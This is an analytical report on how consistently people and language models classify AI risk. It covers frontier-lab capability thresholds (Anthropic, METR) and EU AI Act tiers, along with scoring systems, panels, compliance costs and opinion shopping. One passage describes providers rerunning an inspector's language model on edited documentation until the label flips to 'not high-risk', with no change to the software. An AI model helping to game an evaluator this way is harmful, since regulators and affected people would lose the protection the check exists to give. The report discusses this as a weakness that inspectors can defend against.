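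The choice of method accounts for much of this range. METR's main analysis of a combined benchmark score gave 1.9. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies.

The size of an acceleration also depends on the baseline. According to Brinsa, METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, part of which was relatively slow for Anthropic. The threshold in Cotra's summary refers instead to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. The same progress would be a smaller acceleration against a faster baseline.

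Raters also have to decide how much of the acceleration comes from AI. METR's subjective estimate was about 80% as of October, while Anthropic's own staff had no consensus. If progress is twice as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of 1.8. Anthropic would then have crossed the threshold if it requires the overall pace to double with AI as a plausible main cause, but not if it requires AI's own contribution to double the pace.

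Experts can give different weight to even the same piece of evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but Cotra thinks it fits surprisingly well with her own calculation that researchers' labour must grow about tenfold for overall progress to double. In her model, better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they must arrive two to three times as fast to double it. Better algorithms in turn depend on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these two inputs matter equally, labour must grow by the square of two to three, or four to nine times. She raises the figure to about ten because new ideas get harder to find.

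Cotra concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz also objects to Anthropic's decision that the threshold does not apply to Mythos 5.2. The table lists the verdicts on acceleration.

| Rater | What they judged | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public risk report, August | Models as of 15 July | Below a factor of 2 |
| Anthropic, September | Mythos 5.1 | Not crossed |
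| Anthropic, filing for its stock market listing, November | The company's progress | "May imminently meet" the threshold |
| METR, November | Models as of 15 July | Plausibly crossed |
| Cotra, November | Progress up to October | Apparently crossed |
| Mowshowitz, November | Mythos 5.2 | Should count as crossed |

These verdicts can't be turned into an agreement score because they concern different dates and models, and because Cotra and Mowshowitz, who both relied on METR's report, are not independent raters.

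The raters also saw different evidence. Anthropic published the report without most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Cotra had not seen the full version. Even METR and the Anthropic researchers who had seen the evidence were very unsure how to combine it, so publishing everything would probably reduce the disagreement but not end it.

METR also tested Mythos 5.2 before its release, with less access to internal information. METR (2026) judged that the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was not certain. This is consistent with METR's finding about acceleration, because a model can cross the threshold either by replacing researchers or by doubling the pace of progress. A rater who considers only replacement will reach a more reassuring answer.

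### Safeguards when nobody can rule a threshold out

Anthropic avoids much of this trouble for known biological and chemical weapons by acting without a definite answer. It writes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model has crossed the CB-1 threshold, so it "conservatively" treats its recent models as if they had and applies the matching safeguards. These include classifiers (programs that block dangerous exchanges as they happen) and protection against theft of the model.

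In May 2025 Anthropic put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. In July OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. In August Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an alert level set below its capability threshold. A researcher who coded these three decisions as "crossed" or "not crossed" could easily record a disagreement, although all three companies had responded to similar uncertainty with extra precautions.

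Applying safeguards whenever experts can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold makes agreement on the label less important. If one expert puts the chance that a model has crossed CB-1 at 30% and another at 80%, both can accept that it can't be ruled out, so the same safeguards apply. But they now have to agree on how low the chance must be to rule it out, and they might disagree about 2%. The practice also makes over-classification more likely, which has its own drawbacks.

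Disagreement over whether a model has crossed a threshold becomes harder to see when the safeguards are already in place. Anthropic says it may spend less time discussing the question in that case. In the September system card, it wrote in different places that Mythos 5.1 "has" CB-1 capabilities, that it treats such models conservatively as having them, and that the model's abilities "may" cross the threshold. The three claims differ, but they lead to the same safeguards, so nobody has much reason to choose between them.

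Once a company has treated one model as dangerous, it usually gives the next model the same label. In classifying Mythos 5.1, Anthropic argued partly that it is more capable than earlier models that already had the CB-1 safeguards. This makes labels consistent over time, but if the first decision was too cautious, the company is likely to repeat the mistake with later models.

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but restricted some advanced biology research anyway. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that everyone can use the version of the newest model with strong safeguards, and approved organisations can apply for the other version. A rater who thought Mythos 5.1 had crossed CB-2 would have less to object to than the classification alone suggests.

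The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier. While this safeguard was failing, experts who disagreed about CB-1 might have wrongly thought that the answer made no practical difference.

Anthropic has not applied the same reasoning to automated research. The company privately considered it plausible that the acceleration exceeded 2, and METR considered it plausible that the July models had crossed the threshold. For CB-1, that much doubt would have been enough to treat the threshold as crossed. Anthropic and METR both still judged the overall risk to be low, but that is a weak reason to wait for certainty, because the threshold is meant to provide a warning before the risk is high.

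### The EU Code of Practice

Developers in the EU are not completely free to set these thresholds. Companies can use the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk, which the Act identifies mainly by the computing power used to train them.

A company that follows the Code must define risk tiers for its models in advance. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and the company may release a model only if all its systemic risks are at a level it has defined as acceptable. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that this is meant to stop companies from using their discretion around the time of release, when they have most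 to gain from a lenient assessment.

Unlike training computation, the ability to "functionally substitute" for a world-leading specialist isn't measurable in the ordinary sense. Anthropic's rule that a third of the experts must give a model the top score comes closer to being measurable, because two people who count the scores will get the same result. But the rule still depends on the judgement of the experts who give the scores, and nobody has measured their agreement in a comparable way.

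Each company also chooses the level of risk it accepts, so two developers could place equally dangerous models in different tiers while both apply their own rules correctly. By contrast, raters under the AI Act's high-risk rules all interpret the same text, and the Court of Justice can eventually rule on what it means. Anyone comparing capability thresholds across companies first has to check whether the tiers mean the same thing.

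The Code is more specific about who is responsible for the decision. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the commitment that requires companies to assign four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that the process works. The people in these roles need enough staff, money, information and computing power.

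Anthropic said in April that its subject experts write up their findings, colleagues comment on them, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision. Brinsa says the officer is Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company. McCandlish wrote in November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

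When one person makes the decision, each model gets a single official label, even if experts disagree about it. The Code's assurance role adds someone to check the process, but a checker who starts from the officer's conclusion is not an independent rater. Neither were the reviewers who saw a language model's label before they classified the German startups. To learn how often a second officer would decide differently, a company would have to give two people the same evidence and have each decide before seeing the other's answer.

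## What brings raters closer together

Companies and regulators can try to reduce disagreement by explaining the rules better, training raters, replacing overall judgement with a formula, asking several people or using a language model. Researchers have tested most of these remedies, though often outside AI regulation and sometimes without measuring agreement. Measuring agreement matters because raters can find a tool helpful even if it doesn't bring them closer together, as with the Delft decision tree on borderline cases.

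### Definitions and examples

Schnitzer and colleagues, who work at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, tested their web tool on 78 employees of a global industrial company. Eleven each classified one of their own AI systems on a video call while the researchers watched. The other 67 used the tool alone while it recorded their clicks.

Next to each question, users could open definitions, examples of classified systems, a link to the legal text or an expert's contact details. They opened definitions and examples most often. Only six of the 67 clicked on the expert's details, yet in the questionnaire they rated having an expert available as the most helpful kind of support. The researchers think an expert is very valuable to the few people who need one and irrelevant to the rest. The links to the legal text helped least.

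Of the 67 people who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with at least one question. Nine of them named the question about whether another EU product law covers the system and requires a third-party assessment. To answer it, a user has to know what 20 other laws cover and when each requires an outside assessor. Clearer wording in the AI Act can't supply that knowledge. Schnitzer and colleagues recommend giving users a short summary and example products for each law.

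The figure of 21 probably understates the problem, because people who confidently misread a question don't report difficulty. In the observed sessions, several people answered the question about prohibited practices by imagining how someone might misuse their system instead of considering its intended purpose, which often led to the wrong tier. An engineer who knows the term "safety component" from machinery law could also apply that law's definition without noticing that the AI Act defines it differently.

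The study could not measure agreement because the participants brought their own systems. Schnitzer and colleagues conclude that explanations and examples support "more consistent classification outcomes", but they found only that people used this help and valued it. A direct test would give the same 20 systems to two groups of employees and show the examples to only one group.

*Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021), a study for the research centre CSET, compared raters with and without help. Aiken recruited 361 people in the United States through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They read short descriptions of AI systems and rated features such as how autonomous each system was and how much it could affect people. They made 1,831 classifications using four frameworks.

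Some of the people who used the first framework also received a rubric, a table summarising what each level meant. They classified systems more consistently and accurately than those without it. Because the rubric was assigned at random, this is good evidence that a one-page summary helps people with no special training.

Aiken also credits descriptive labels with improving agreement. The best of the three simpler frameworks replaced "high", "medium" and "low" autonomy with "action", "decision" and "perception", which describe what the system does without a person. But under that framework, raters were consistent about autonomy for only two of the eight systems, compared with five for impact. The impact ratings accounted for most of the framework's lead and still used "high", "medium" and "low", so the new labels can't be the main reason for it.

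Aiken also set a low standard for consistency, calling a rating consistent if at least 65% of people chose the same level. If exactly 65% do so on a three-level scale, two people picked at random agree only 48% to 55% of the time. A consistent rating could also be wrong. For a program that predicts how drugs interact, 76% of people chose medium autonomy, while the experts' answer was low autonomy.

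### Scoring rules

A scoring rule splits a judgement into smaller ones and combines them with a fixed formula or table. Car makers, for example, score each hazard on how severe an injury could be, how often the dangerous situation arises and whether people could still avoid harm. A table turns the three scores into one of five levels, from ordinary quality management (QM) through A, B and C to D, the strictest. As with the AI Act's tiers, the level determines how much work the developer has to do.

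The standard says little about how to choose the three scores. *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017) sets out detailed rules for scoring severity and the ability to avoid harm, based on speeds, distances and braking. Twelve car-safety specialists worked in three groups, and each group had to agree on its ratings for two hazards of a slow driverless pod. The groups rated the hazards four times, twice without the rules and twice with them.

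| Round | Rules | Largest gap between groups: pod hits a pedestrian or cyclist | Largest gap between groups: pod brakes without reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 2 levels | 2 levels |
| 2 | No | 3 levels | 1 level |
| 3 | Yes | 2 levels | 2 levels |
| 4 | Yes | 2 levels | None |

The researchers changed the members of the groups after rounds 1 and 3, so the cleanest comparison is between rounds 2 and 3, when the same people worked together. With the rules, the groups moved closer together on one hazard and further apart on the other. They agreed completely on the braking hazard in round 4, but by then everyone had discussed it four times, with different colleagues. No group did all four rounds without the rules, so it's impossible to tell whether the rules helped.

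Even that agreement was partly accidental. All three groups arrived at level A, but one scored the severity of the hazard higher than the others did, and differences in the groups' other scores canceled this out. Raters of the job-description program could likewise reach the same tier for different reasons.

The rules also created some disagreement. In round 2, all three groups gave the collision the highest severity score, but two lowered it once they had the rules. Under the rules, a collision with a pod travelling faster than 16 km/h gets the second-highest score if the pedestrian is moving at less than 2 km/h, and the highest if the pedestrian is walking at normal speed. The hazard description gave neither speed, so the groups had to assume both. Khastgir and colleagues report that different assumptions led to different scores, and that participants wanted examples and more instruction.

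More precise rules for classifying AI systems require more precise descriptions of those systems. For example, if a rule made an AI shift planner high-risk when it changed more than 10% of an employee's hours, two raters with only the sales brochure would have to guess the percentage.

Security professionals have much more practice with scoring rules. They rate software vulnerabilities with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). A rater answers eight questions, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10, which falls into one of five levels from "none" to "critical". Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 people who use the system at work to score four vulnerabilities each.

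The professionals disagreed most about "scope", which is whether an attack on one component can affect others. One participant wrote that if you ask ten people, "you get 10 coin tosses". For each of the five vulnerabilities the researchers analysed for scope, about 60% gave one answer and 40% the other, so two professionals chosen at random would agree about 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from tossing coins.

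A disagreement over one answer can be enough to put a vulnerability in a different level. In an example from *Narratives Mislead* (2026), a study of the reports that outside researchers send to companies for a reward, reading a single question differently moves the score by up to 1.4 points.

Raters can also choose their answers to get the result they want. A participant in the CVSS survey thought a flaw deserved a low score and got one by answering that an attacker would need physical access to the machine. Someone sure that a chatbot is harmless could do the same with the questions for the AI Act. A formula makes raters agree only if they answer its questions honestly and in the same way.

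### Training, experience and practice

In the survey by Wunder and colleagues, people with more years of CVSS experience did not score more accurately. People who had taken an official training course did not either, but at most 24 of the 196 participants had taken one, too few to conclude that training does not help.

Using the official documentation seems to matter more. People who consulted it while scoring gave more correct answers, as did those who knew how it resolves seven tricky cases. This is only a correlation, and careful people may be more likely both to read the documentation and to answer correctly. All the personal factors together explained only 12% of the differences in accuracy.

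Guidance brings raters closer together only if they read it. In one of the test cases, an attacker plants harmful code on a web page, and it runs when someone opens the page. Raters had to say whether the attack requires a user to do something. According to the official examples it does, because the victim has to visit the page, but only 58% of the professionals said so. About 30% had never consulted the documentation, which is spread over three documents. Raters could neglect the European Commission's long draft guidelines too. To produce agreement, the guidelines should show the relevant example next to the question a rater is answering, as the Siemens and Munich tool does.

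Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same vulnerabilities again. Wunder and colleagues report that 68% of these participants changed their severity level for at least one, and that 43% of all the repeated ratings changed. So a good part of the disagreement between professionals may not reflect lasting differences of opinion.

None of the studies of AI risk tiers described so far collected repeat ratings from the same raters. If a lawyer calls a planner high-risk in March and exempt in December, researchers who record only the March rating could mistake a passing impression for her interpretation of the law. Written reasons would help, because she could check in December what had persuaded her in March.

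Training individuals may not remove differences between organisations. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) compares scores from the many organisations that register vulnerabilities with those in the main US government database. The scores still differ, and how they differ depends partly on the type of organisation. Providers and inspectors could also differ under the AI Act, since only the provider pays for compliance if a system is high-risk.

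The most encouraging result comes from *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a system that lets AI agents make payments. Eight people from universities and companies rated threats to the system after practising on two examples. They answered 21 questions about each threat, and the researchers calculated a severity level from the answers instead of asking raters to choose one. Pairs of raters' answers produced the same level 92.3% of the time.

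That figure is not corrected for chance, so it would be less impressive if most of the threats belonged to one level. No group skipped the practice, so the high agreement could come from the practice, the detailed questions or easy cases. Still, two practice examples take little effort, and a market surveillance authority could easily require them of new inspectors.

### Several raters

Another remedy is to have several people rate each system and combine their ratings. Each person should write down a rating before the group talks. Otherwise people may follow a confident senior colleague, and nobody can tell afterwards how many agreed from the start.

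Discussion is still useful for correcting oversights. If two of five raters missed the line about punctuality scores in the shift planner's brochure, a colleague can point it out. The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, is meant to keep this benefit without the social pressure. Panel members rate each case anonymously, an organiser sends them a summary of the ratings and the reasons, and they may then revise their answers. Panels usually repeat this once or twice.

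Ratings normally converge from round to round, but not always for good reasons. Fred Woudenberg reviewed the evidence on the Delphi method in 1991 and concluded that panels reach consensus mainly through pressure to conform, because members see the group's position. An organiser can reduce this pressure by sending members the reasons for the ratings without the vote count. Only first-round ratings should be used to measure inter-rater reliability, because later ratings are no longer independent.

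Consensus within one panel doesn't mean that another panel would agree. Every group of car-safety specialists reached a consensus, but the groups' ratings differed by as much as three levels. To test a panel procedure, researchers need at least two panels that rate the same systems independently.

The simplest way to combine ratings is a majority vote. Suppose three raters decide whether systems are high-risk, each is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

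$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896$$

If three raters each classify 80% of systems correctly and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is correct 89.6% of the time. With five such raters, it would be correct 94% of the time. But if all three learned the same wrong reading of Article 6 from the same law-firm briefing, they would misclassify the same systems, and the vote would be no more accurate than a single rater.

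Most real panels are probably somewhere in between. In the table's middle row, misleading wording causes every rater to misclassify the same 15% of systems, and their other mistakes are independent.

| Mistakes | One rater is right | Majority of three is right | Two such panels agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 80% | 90% | 81% |
| Mostly shared | 80% | 84% | 98% |
| All shared | 80% | 80% | 100% |

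The last column shows the results if the wording misleads both panels in the same way. As raters' mistakes become more similar, the panels agree more and voting helps less. A regulator who saw only the 98% agreement might think the panels were excellent, even though they misclassify one system in six. Choosing raters with different training and employers would therefore make sense, but they will probably disagree more often.

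Voting makes ratings less accurate if most raters misread the rule. In the CVSS survey, only 74 of the 196 professionals (38%) knew that "availability" refers to the service and not to its data. A majority vote among three of them picked at random would give the wrong answer about two times in three.

Panels also take a lot of staff time. Khastgir and colleagues considered having a second team check the first team's assumptions, but thought this would take too much time and staff for the car industry. Starting with two raters and calling a third only if they disagree gives the same result as a three-person vote with fewer ratings. In the example with independent mistakes, the first two raters disagree on 32% of systems. When there are more than two tiers, the third rater may choose a tier that neither of the others chose, so the panel needs a tie-break rule in advance.

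### Language models as raters

A language model can read a product's documentation in seconds, and every company could use the same model. The best evidence on how well models match legal experts comes from a related task, judging whether a high-risk system complies with the AI Act. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) used a small language model to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for invented systems, such as software that scores borrowers or monitors exams. The model had instructions to build violations into two-thirds of the excerpts.

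Six legal experts attended a training session, and three of them rated each excerpt from 1 to 5 on how likely it was that the system complied with a particular article. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.651, just below the minimum of 0.667 set by Krippendorff. For one excerpt about credit scoring, the scores were 1, 5 and 5.

Of the six raters, one scored about 0.9 points lower than the group on average and another 0.6 points higher. Without these two, alpha rises to 0.786. Marino and colleagues kept both raters' scores because it would have been wrong to remove people after seeing the results. A regulator could instead give all its inspectors the same test cases, find those who are unusually strict or lenient, and show them how their colleagues decided.

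Ten language models then rated the same excerpts. Their agreement with the median expert, measured by a weighted kappa, ranged from 0.624 for OpenAI's o3 mini to 0.863 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's ratings were within one point of the median on all but seven excerpts. These models date from 2025 or earlier. Current models are much more capable, so they would probably match the experts at least as well.

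The 0.863 measures the model's agreement with the median of three experts, while the 0.651 measures the experts' agreement with each other. A median smooths out the experts' individual habits, so it is easier to match than any one of them. The two figures therefore don't show that the model agrees with experts better than they agree with each other. A fair test would also compare each expert with the median of the others.

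Some models were also biased toward leniency. The weakest, o3 mini, gave a higher compliance score than the median expert for 54% of the excerpts and a lower one for only 2%. When Marino and colleagues told another model, GPT-4o, to be harsh and critical, it became less lenient but matched the experts less well overall.

*AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues, 2026) tested the choice of tier itself. One language model wrote 339 descriptions of AI systems, each meant to fit a given tier. A smaller model, mistral-small3.2, looked up relevant articles of the Act and assigned each description a tier. In the table, precision is the share of the model's labels for a tier that were right, recall is the share of that tier's systems that the model labelled correctly, and F1 combines the two.

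| Tier | Descriptions | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| High-risk | 86 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Limited | 84 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Minimal | 99 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

The model correctly classified only about 29 of the 99 minimal-risk systems and put most of the others in the limited tier. Davvetas and colleagues attribute this to the Act not defining the two tiers clearly, but their own definitions may be part of the problem. The benchmark ties the limited tier to Article 10, which sets data rules for high-risk systems, as well as to the Act's transparency duties. Their prompt asked the model to consider privacy, misuse and civil liberties, but not whether the system interacts with people or generates content.

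The answers counted as correct are also only the tiers that the first model was told to write about, and the researchers say that legal experts still need to check them. One system labelled high-risk manipulates social media posts to influence voters, which the researchers admit could be prohibited. The scores therefore measure how often one model identified the tier that another had been given. They are little evidence of how often a lawyer would agree, and no evidence of how well today's leading models would do.

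Performance can also vary within a single task. In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025) had five families of models score more than 31,000 software vulnerabilities. The results depended on both the model and the question, and ChatGPT-5 was the most precise. The researchers recommend fuller descriptions of the vulnerabilities, much as the car-safety specialists asked for more information about the pod.

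If a company has a person check every label the model assigns, it may not save any work. *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, from the think tank IAPS, makes this point about export controls, where officials decide which category of restricted goods a product belongs to. Checking a classification properly takes as much effort as making one, so the model has to be at least as reliable as an official to be useful. IAPS tried some example questions on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, but did not calculate a score. A quick check takes less effort, but reviewers who see the model's label first tend to accept it.

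### Why a perfectly consistent model can mislead

A developer can set up a language model so that it nearly always gives the same answer to the same input. If researchers ran it 100 times on 50 systems and treated each run as a separate rater, alpha would be close to 1, but only because the same rater had answered 100 times. For example, a model that treats any software that changes employees' hours as high-risk would put the customer-flow shift planner in the high-risk tier every time, even if that reading of the law were wrong.

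If every provider used this model, their classifications would match across the EU, which would benefit companies that want equal treatment. But one mistake would affect thousands of products at once, and few dissenting raters would be left to point it out.

Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes, but models from different companies learn from much of the same text, and researchers often give them the same instructions. In the German startup count, human reviewers still overturned many of the high-risk labels chosen by a vote of five models.

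Better tests change the prompt between runs. A researcher can reword the product description without altering the facts, translate it into another EU language or ask the model to make the best case for a different tier. If the label changes, the system may be a borderline case, or the model may be reacting to style. *Narratives Mislead* uses another check that would suit the AI Act. It recomputes the CVSS score from the model's answers to the individual CVSS questions, which distinguishes a misjudged answer from an arithmetic mistake. For a shift planner, a simple program could derive the tier from the model's answers about profiling, intended purpose and the exemption, so a reviewer could see which answer decided the result.

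A model that classifies consistently is also easier to manipulate. Marino and colleagues warn that developers could adjust their documentation to get a favourable assessment. A provider with access to the inspector's model could edit its documentation and rerun the model until the label changed to "not high-risk", without changing the software. Inspectors can make this harder by testing the product itself and keeping some of their questions secret.

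## What misclassification costs and how much agreement a tiered rule needs

Suppose two rival companies sell nearly identical tools for organising job applicants' CVs. Each has 50 employees and €5 million in annual revenue. One company's lawyer classifies its tool as high-risk, while the other's lawyer claims the exemption. The most widely quoted estimate puts the first company's compliance costs at €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year, or 4% to 6% of its revenue. The second company has only a little paperwork.

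If the tools are exempt, the first company has wasted most of that money. If they are high-risk, the second company has an unfair advantage, and applicants go without the protection the law requires. For example, the second company may never have tested whether its tool hides older people's CVs.

When two lawyers classify the same AI system differently, at least one of them must be wrong, so the number of disagreements is also the minimum number of errors. If they disagree on 100 of 1,000 systems, they make at least 100 errors between them, or an average of at least 50 each. The total is higher if they also agree on some wrong classifications.

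Unreliable labels also make it hard for authorities to plan. When the Commission proposed amending the Act in November 2025, its calculations implied that about 74,000 companies in the EU develop AI. It assumed that 10% of them, or 7,425, provide a high-risk system. But the 10% comes from the old estimate for applications, not companies. If the share were a quarter, as the appliedAI Institute for Europe found for German startups, there would be more than 18,000. Startups aren't typical of all companies, so the true figure could well be lower.

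Lenient classifications could also mislead authorities about how many inspectors they need. If most providers of systems whose tier is in doubt claim they are not high-risk, few systems appear in the high-risk register, and a small inspection team looks sufficient.

### Where the €216,000 comes from

The estimate comes from the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies prepared for the Commission's 2021 proposal. They started from the figures of Koen Cobbaert, a health software specialist at Philips, who estimated what a company with 100 employees pays to bring one medical device to market. Of 11 people who gave feedback at a workshop, six thought his figures were the most realistic.

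The researchers then assumed that half of most set-up and audit costs stay the same whatever the company's size, and scaled down the rest. Their figures give this breakdown for a company with 50 employees, one product and no existing quality management system (a set of documented procedures for controlling how it develops products):

| First-year cost | Thousand euros |
|---|---|
| Setting up a quality management system | 60–120 |
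| Setting up an information security system | 23 |
| Outside audits and review of documents | 60–88 |
| One full-time compliance employee | 62 |
| Documentation and training | 11–26 |
| Total | 216–319 |

A company that already has a quality management system would pay €159,000 to €202,000. This range still includes the compliance employee's salary, although according to the study such companies already pay for this work. Without the salary, the range is about €97,000 to €140,000.

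The outside audits may be unnecessary too. The study based its procedure on the one for medical devices, but the final Act lets most providers of systems listed in Annex III check their own compliance. Removing the audits and document review lowers the original range to about €156,000 to €231,000.

Other assumptions make the estimate too low. The study priced staff time at €32 an hour, which most experts at a workshop considered too little for AI specialists. It did not include the cost of delays in reaching the market. It estimated separately that meeting the technical requirements, such as those for data and robustness, costs about €29,000 per product each year.

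Startups expected similar costs, but their answers add little evidence. In the *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022), half of the 63 startups that answered a question about costs expected to pay €160,000 to €330,000, and nearly a fifth expected more. These were forecasts, because the Act did not apply yet, and one startup with four employees replied that it couldn't estimate the cost. Some of the startups had probably seen the official figures.

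### The dispute over €31 billion

In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, calculated that the law would cost European businesses €31 billion over five years. CEPS replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the Center had misused the study, probably by multiplying all expected spending on AI by 17%, the study's estimate of compliance costs as a share of a system's value.

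The arithmetic supports CEPS. The study's higher forecast for EU investment in AI from 2021 to 2025 totals €182 billion, and 17% of that is €31 billion. But the 17% applies only to high-risk systems, and only to companies that don't already do any of the required work. Assuming 10% of systems are high-risk, and allowing for existing good practice, the cost under the study's higher forecast is €2.4 billion over the same five years. Outside assessments raise it to €4.4 billion.

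CEPS also objected to the Center's figure of €400,000 for a small business. The Center had apparently taken the top of the range for setting up a new quality management system and assessing one product, then added €71,400 in yearly costs. CEPS agreed that such costs matter to small companies, but pointed out that only companies without a quality management system pay them in full.

Ben Mueller, who wrote the Center's paper, defended counting the quality management system. Commission staff called this "misleading" because most companies that make AI already have one, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021). Both have a point, since an established maker of medical software has such a system but a new company selling its first hiring tool may not.

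Mueller also said, correctly, that the debate depended on what fraction of AI systems would be high-risk. If raters put 20% of systems in that tier instead of 10%, the study's total for the EU doubles, even if the cost per company stays the same.

In the 2025 proposal, the Commission started from its 2021 estimate that compliance and verification would cost €200 million to €600 million a year. It calculated that applying the rules before technical standards were ready would add 34%, or €68 million to €204 million.

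The 34% came from a survey of companies that had volunteered to prepare for the Act early. A fifth expected costs to rise by more than 80%, 13% expected a rise of 50% to 80%, and 27% expected a rise of 20% to 50%. The other 40% gave no figure. The average comes to 34% only if those companies expected no increase. Among the companies that answered, the average was about 57%. So there is still no estimate based on what companies actually pay, and there can't be a good one until the high-risk rules apply.

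Even a correct total of compliance spending would leave out the loss from products that companies decide not to build. Some companies told CEPS's researchers that they might avoid regulated AI altogether. That would lower the total, but customers would lose tools that might have been useful to them.

### A rule for doubtful cases

A provider that can't be sure of its system's tier still has to choose one. Let $p$ be the probability that the system is high-risk. Treating it as high-risk is a mistake with probability $1-p$, and treating it as not high-risk is a mistake with probability $p$. The high-risk label therefore has the lower expected cost if

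$$(1-p)\,C_{\text{over}} < p\,C_{\text{under}}$$

where $C_{\text{over}}$ is the cost of over-classification and $C_{\text{under}}$ the cost of under-classification. Rearranging gives the cut-off:

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{over}}}{C_{\text{over}}+C_{\text{under}}}$$

If over-classification costs €0.25 million and under-classification €1 million, the cut-off for choosing the high-risk tier is a probability of 0.25/1.25, or 20%, that the system is high-risk. At a probability of 30%, choosing the high-risk tier has an expected cost of €175,000, and choosing the lower tier €300,000. At 10%, the expected costs are €225,000 and €100,000, so the lower tier is better.

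The €0.25 million is close to the estimate for a company with 50 employees, but it covers only the first year. Two more years at €71,400 each raise it to about €0.39 million and the cut-off to 28%. The €1 million is invented. Gasiola and colleagues note that the Commission said in 2021 it could not put a monetary value on the Act's effect on fundamental rights, so only one of the two costs in the formula has an official estimate.

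People who agree on all the facts can still choose different cut-offs, because they count different costs. In this example, everyone agrees that over-classification costs €0.25 million:

| Who decides | Cost of under-classification | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| A provider that counts only its own expected fines and lost sales | €0.1 million | 71% |
| A regulator that also counts harm to applicants | €1 million | 20% |
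| A campaigner who gives that harm much more weight | €4.75 million | 5% |

If all three put the probability at 30%, the provider chooses the lower tier and the others choose high-risk. A study that collected only their labels would record a disagreement about the system, when they disagree only about how bad each mistake would be. Asking raters for a probability as well as a label would reveal this.

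Critics who object to weighing rights against costs might still accept the formula as a description of what happens under uncertainty, since choosing any tier carries some risk of a mistake. The formula also doesn't change the law. If a court decides that a system is high-risk, the duties applied all along, even if the provider had thought that ruling unlikely.

### Asking until a lawyer says yes

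Under self-assessment, the person who chooses the tier works for the company that saves money if the tier is low. That company can also choose which lawyer to believe. If each lawyer has a 40% chance of calling a system exempt, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one of three does so is

$$1 - 0.6^3 = 0.784$$

or 78%. Most lawyers think the system is high-risk, yet the company can usually get a signed opinion saying that it isn't. Accountants call this practice opinion shopping.

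A company can do this without meaning to cheat. It may ask for a second opinion only when the first is unfavorable, which seems reasonable with €250,000 at stake. That alone raises the chance of an exemption from 40% to 64%.

Higher agreement makes opinion shopping harder. If only 5% of lawyers would exempt the system, three independent opinions give the company a 14% chance of at least one exempting it, and the company would need to ask 20 lawyers on average to find one who would. Opinions from lawyers who have read the same guidelines are also less independent, so asking another lawyer helps less.

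Investors may add to the pressure. In the *AI Act Impact Survey*, the 15 participating venture capital firms generally considered high-risk startups less attractive. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's funding data, which go up to July 2024, don't show this preference. High-risk startups had raised €7.2 million on average and low-risk ones €5.7 million. But much of that money predates the final law, and a few very large investments raise the averages.

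The same survey found that 33% to 50% of 113 startups would call their system high-risk, which shows little sign of strategic under-classification. But their answers affected only the argument for lighter rules, which a high share of high-risk systems supported. Some of the same founders may rate their products as less risky when the high-risk label costs them money.

### Evidence from other rules

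No one can observe strategic classification under Article 6 until the rule applies. The closest evidence in AI comes from New York City, which since 2023 has required employers to publish a bias audit if they use certain automated hiring tools. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide whether theirs do. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that 18 had published audits.

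The other 373 employers may have broken the law, used no such tool or decided that their tool fell outside the definition. Outsiders can't tell which. The study therefore shows that a self-assessed rule can make it almost impossible to detect when employers choose a convenient reading of the definition, though it doesn't prove that they did.

Official inspectors had trouble too. The city's enforcement agency reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. In December 2025, the state comptroller reported that its auditors had reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

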